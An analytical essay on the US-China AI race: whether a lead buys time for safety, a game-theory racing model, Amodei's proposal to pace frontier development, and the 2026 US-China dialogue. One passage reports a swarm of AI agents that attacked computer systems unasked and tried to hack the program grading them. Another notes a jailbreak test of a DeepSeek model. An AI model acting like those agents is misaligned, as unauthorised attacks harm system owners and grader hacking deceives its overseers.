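Hadshar and Davidson favor working on safeguards that help whether or not projects merge, rather than campaigning for or against a merger. For the allies, the details of a merger would matter more than the number of projects. A joint project with Dutch, Japanese and British governors could give them the vote they lack, but an American one would only put everything they depend on under a single foreign authority.

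Several projects in different countries would be a stronger check than several in California, since no president could give orders to all of them. This would mean letting allies buy enough chips to train frontier models themselves and accepting that some of those models would compete with Claude and ChatGPT. It would also spread compute more thinly and give spies more places to attack, so the coalition's lead over China might shrink.

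## Whether a lead buys time for safety or speeds up the race

Letting several allies train frontier models would probably shrink the coalition's lead over China. Anthropic thinks a small lead is dangerous for everyone, because a company with a rival close behind has to hurry and may not have time to test a model thoroughly before releasing it. If this is right, a large American lead would make people safer in every country, including China, by lowering the risk that someone builds AI that nobody can control. Critics think that trying to gain such a lead is what makes everyone hurry.

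### Anthropic's case against a close race

Anthropic predicted in its May paper that if Chinese models were level with or just behind American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster and skip sensible precautions. Governments might also avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large, because Washington would have more leverage.

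The paper's evidence is mostly about Chinese companies. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round the model's safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

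These figures are a good reason not to want the least careful companies to build powerful AI first, but they don't show that a close race causes carelessness. The American companies did far better on the same test even though their Chinese rivals were only months behind. A longer lead would delay the date when a poorly protected model could help a terrorist, which is useful if defenders prepare in the meantime, but it wouldn't make Chinese models safer.

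The claim about negotiations also covers only China's motives. A large American lead would give China more reason to want an agreement but the United States less reason to offer one. Beijing might also doubt that the United States would keep its promises once China had no way to punish it for breaking them.

### A race that nobody wins

The physicist Max Tegmark argued, in his essay calling the entente a delusion, that a race to build uncontrollable AI has no winner. The side that finishes first in an ordinary arms race is better off, but if the first superintelligent system escapes its makers' control, they lose along with everyone else, whichever country they are from.

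Amodei agrees that companies could lose control of AI, but he is more hopeful that they can learn to control it in time. A lead of a year or two could give safety researchers enough time if that is all they need, but not if they need 20 years. The leader also meets new dangers first, so it cannot learn from anyone else's mistakes.

Some advocates of winning the race now worry that humanity will lose control of AI. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, once told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He urged researchers to leave the "default path".

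Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, losing control of AI, and undermining liberal democracy.

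As Leopold Aschenbrenner warned, a country about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival first. Both countries would be tempted to skip safety precautions, and the winning government would hold the kind of concentrated power that Amodei and Altman warn about.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. Aschenbrenner, in arguing against a treaty, treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is worthless.

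The type of dilemma depends on how dangerous the technology is. As an invented example, suppose the American government values a safe victory at 10, a world in which both sides hold back at 6, and a defeat or a disaster at 0. Suppose also that whoever wins a race has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that each side is equally likely to win if both race. The table gives the average value of each outcome to the United States.

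| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6 | 0 |
| United States races | 5 | 2.5 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too, so this is a trust dilemma. But if the chance of disaster is only 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 8, and the United States would break the agreement. With these values, the kind of dilemma changes at a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

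Even at 50 per cent, the United States should hold back only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that China will do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence, and so could an agreement under which a breach would do less harm to the victim.

The paper's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks the risk of disaster is small will see a prisoner's dilemma even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the real danger. Research that convinced both governments of the danger could make an agreement easier to reach, even if the size of the lead stayed the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

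### Why a rival might attack the leader

China could act to stop the United States from pulling ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and, in an extreme case, bomb the datacenters. Because every country would know this, none could safely make a bid for dominance. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

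If the threat works, it prevents the outcome Amodei and Altman warn about. But it also limits how far ahead the United States can get, because the same threat applies to an American project. Even if Anthropic regards a lead as extra time for safety work, Beijing could see it as the last chance to act.

A threat of this kind works only if each side knows what would trigger it. Satellites can photograph datacenters but can't detect software improvements, so an attacker might strike too early or too late. Experts disagree about whether the idea can work. Rendall and colleagues cite a response by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who tried to identify what would have to change for the threat to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

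Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that he thinks Amodei wants. Neither of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 includes a Chinese attack on American AI. In the favourable one, Anthropic assumes that the American advantage deters aggression. That is plausible once the lead is secure, but less so while China could still prevent the United States from securing it.

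### A model of how rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that supports parts of both Anthropic's case and its critics' case.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

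Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The two options are equally good when

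*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

If the leader chose a safety level above Δ/*e*, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and overtake. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. The table below applies the formula to a small gap and a large one.

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
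| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Anthropic's claim about the gap holds in this model, because a larger gap lets the leader take more precautions at any level of enmity. But enmity also affects safety, and a policy can change both. Suppose that chip controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, but the accompanying threats raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The danger increases despite the larger lead because enmity doubles while the gap grows by only half.

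The risk also depends on the number of competitors. If teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, everyone knows them, and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team average to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies that include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

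Information can also be harmful in the model. If neither of the two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster at maximum enmity falls from 67 to 50 per cent. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. By this logic, public test scores that show China a few months behind could make American companies less careful. But the teams in the model cannot make binding agreements, and governments would need information about one another to enforce such agreements.

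### What the model leaves out

The gap that matters in the model is between the leader and the runner-up, whoever the runner-up is. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, so a two-year lead over China would not widen that gap. If the top two companies are both American, Anthropic could get the full lead over China it asks for and still feel that it had to hurry. Enmity between companies is presumably lower than between governments, but commercial competition also creates pressure to move fast. A large lead over China would create room for caution only if the American companies also agreed not to race one another.

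The model also gives each team its capability at the start. In reality, countries and companies get ahead by building faster, which may mean taking the risks that the lead is supposed to make unnecessary. This is the critics' strongest point, and the formula can't settle it because it describes only how a team behaves once it is ahead.

The model also leaves out the possibility that rivals copy or sabotage each other's work. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a company that is well behind can also release a dangerous AI system. It assumes that safety work always slows development, although research on controlling AI can also make it more useful. And it treats AI that works as a success, even if its owner uses it to dominate everyone else. A large gap could therefore remove the risk of an accident while creating the concentrated power that Amodei and Altman warn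 against.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Until 2026 Amodei had mainly argued for getting a lead, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he argued for using some of it. He wrote that two developments had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly.

One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

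Amodei thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

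He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on.
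3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

When Amodei calls for pacing, he wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He does not mean that companies should halt training. Alberto recounts that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, and that Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

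Amodei described several levels of agreement for the global step. According to Kumari, the easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require countries to test models for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought a broad limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder still, because a country could gain so much by breaking it. Any agreement would need either strong verification or terms modest enough that a country that cheated would not gain an existential military advantage.

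### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting China pass them. Suppose American companies slow to a fraction *f* of their current pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. A lead of *L* months then lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. A seven-month lead would last 14 months at half speed and 28 months at three-quarters speed. In both cases, when China caught up, American companies would have models they could otherwise have built seven months earlier, so a milder slowdown spreads the extra time over a longer period without adding to it.

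The measured US lead is roughly seven months, and Amodei wants an extra year or two. By his own standard, then, the lead isn't yet long enough for the slowdown he thinks necessary. Kumari reports that Amodei expects tighter chip controls and better protection against theft to widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he fears a catastrophic swarm within six to 12 months, so much of the extra time might come too late.

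An American slowdown would shrink the country's lead less if Chinese companies slowed down too. ChinaTalk argues that to some extent they would have to, because a slower American frontier would give them less to learn from. As a rough example, if following American companies gives Chinese ones six months of progress, and American companies hold back new models for an extra six months, the gap between them might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

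ChinaTalk distinguishes between two ways of slowing down. Restricting what companies can use, such as compute or AI that automates research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying public releases would preserve the lead and might even widen it, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, because companies could keep improving their models in private. The delay could also keep the most powerful AI inside a few companies for longer, where the public couldn't examine it. Embedded evaluators would be especially useful then.

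Anthropic's efforts to stop others copying its models complicate ChinaTalk's argument. Early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China should fall further behind, which would give the United States more time. But China's progress would also depend less on America's, so if America slowed down, China would close the gap faster than it would if it still relied on copying.

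### Objections from both directions

Some critics think any slowdown would help China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win the race either by producing the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Open-weight models cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, so they fit badly with a system of inspections and tests before release. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and Leavy reports three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

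China gained that position while American companies were going at full speed, so a slowdown cannot be the main cause, though it could make matters worse. Kumari cites data showing that some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. If American models improved more slowly, more customers might decide that the cheaper ones were good enough. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose some revenue but doubts it would all go to Chinese competitors. Reaching superintelligence first counts as a victory only if the winner can control it.

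Other critics think Amodei's language and policies make an agreement with China less likely. In his essay, he asks China to cooperate on safety while urging democracies to widen their lead over it. A Chinese official could see a limit on the speed of progress as an agreement to remain in second place. The state-run Global Times wrote that the proposal would curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper would probably criticise almost any American proposal, but an official who wanted an agreement could raise the same concern.

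Xi Jinping, China's leader, made a similar complaint more diplomatically before Amodei published the essay, though unlike Amodei he treats the lead itself as part of the problem. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

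A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote, in response to Claude Mythos Preview, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes this as a sign of how far ahead American AI has moved. People also tend to say such things when they want their own country to arm faster. In the racing model's terms, Mythos may have increased both the gap and the enmity.

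### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay and called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Yet his government was already discussing AI with China during trade talks that month. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

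Later in September Trump received Xi in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The governments also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

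Anthropic expects a lead to make governments more willing to regulate, because they will be less afraid of falling behind. In that remark, Trump instead treated the lead as something he might lose by regulating, even though he already believed that the United States was well ahead. A longer lead might still have reassured him.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on chips in overseas datacenters that Chinese companies could use. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, after China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

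After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". China's account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

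VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it will work. Nobody has said which actions are "major", or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

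Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He later said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also repeated that whoever wins the race wins. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

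These talks are some evidence against both Anthropic and its critics. China agreed to a dialogue when it was months behind rather than one or two years, so a commanding lead was not necessary to start one. But Xi met Trump on the day new chip restrictions took effect, so such restrictions do not rule out talks on safety. Trump still seems to have seen a trade-off between the two. He reportedly postponed tougher chip limits before the trip and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

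Neither side would gain much by breaking the agreements reached so far. An incident channel doesn't slow anyone down, and a country that fails to use it gains no new weapons. This fits Amodei's requirement that agreements without strong verification be modest. Nobody has tested whether a larger American lead would persuade China to accept inspections or limits on recursive self-improvement.

### Whether companies have used their lead to slow down

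American companies have had a lead they could use for safety since 2023, but Epoch AI's index has risen steadily over the past two years, with no sign of a slowdown. Amodei could reply that researchers had little use for extra time until recently, but this does not explain why the companies would act differently now. He blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", and those incentives come mostly from competition with other American companies.

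Companies have shown restraint in releasing individual models. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave its partners time to repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic's lead mattered here, because the delay would have achieved much less if a Chinese company had already released a similar model. ChinaTalk also cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush out their best models rather than keep them internal for months, as American companies often do. But a company can hold back a finished model without slowing its work on the next one.

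In the September essay, Anthropic did not commit to slowing down. The step it took alone was to admit evaluators, who could reveal whether a company is taking enough care. But a company can pass every inspection without slowing down. Amodei left limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up.
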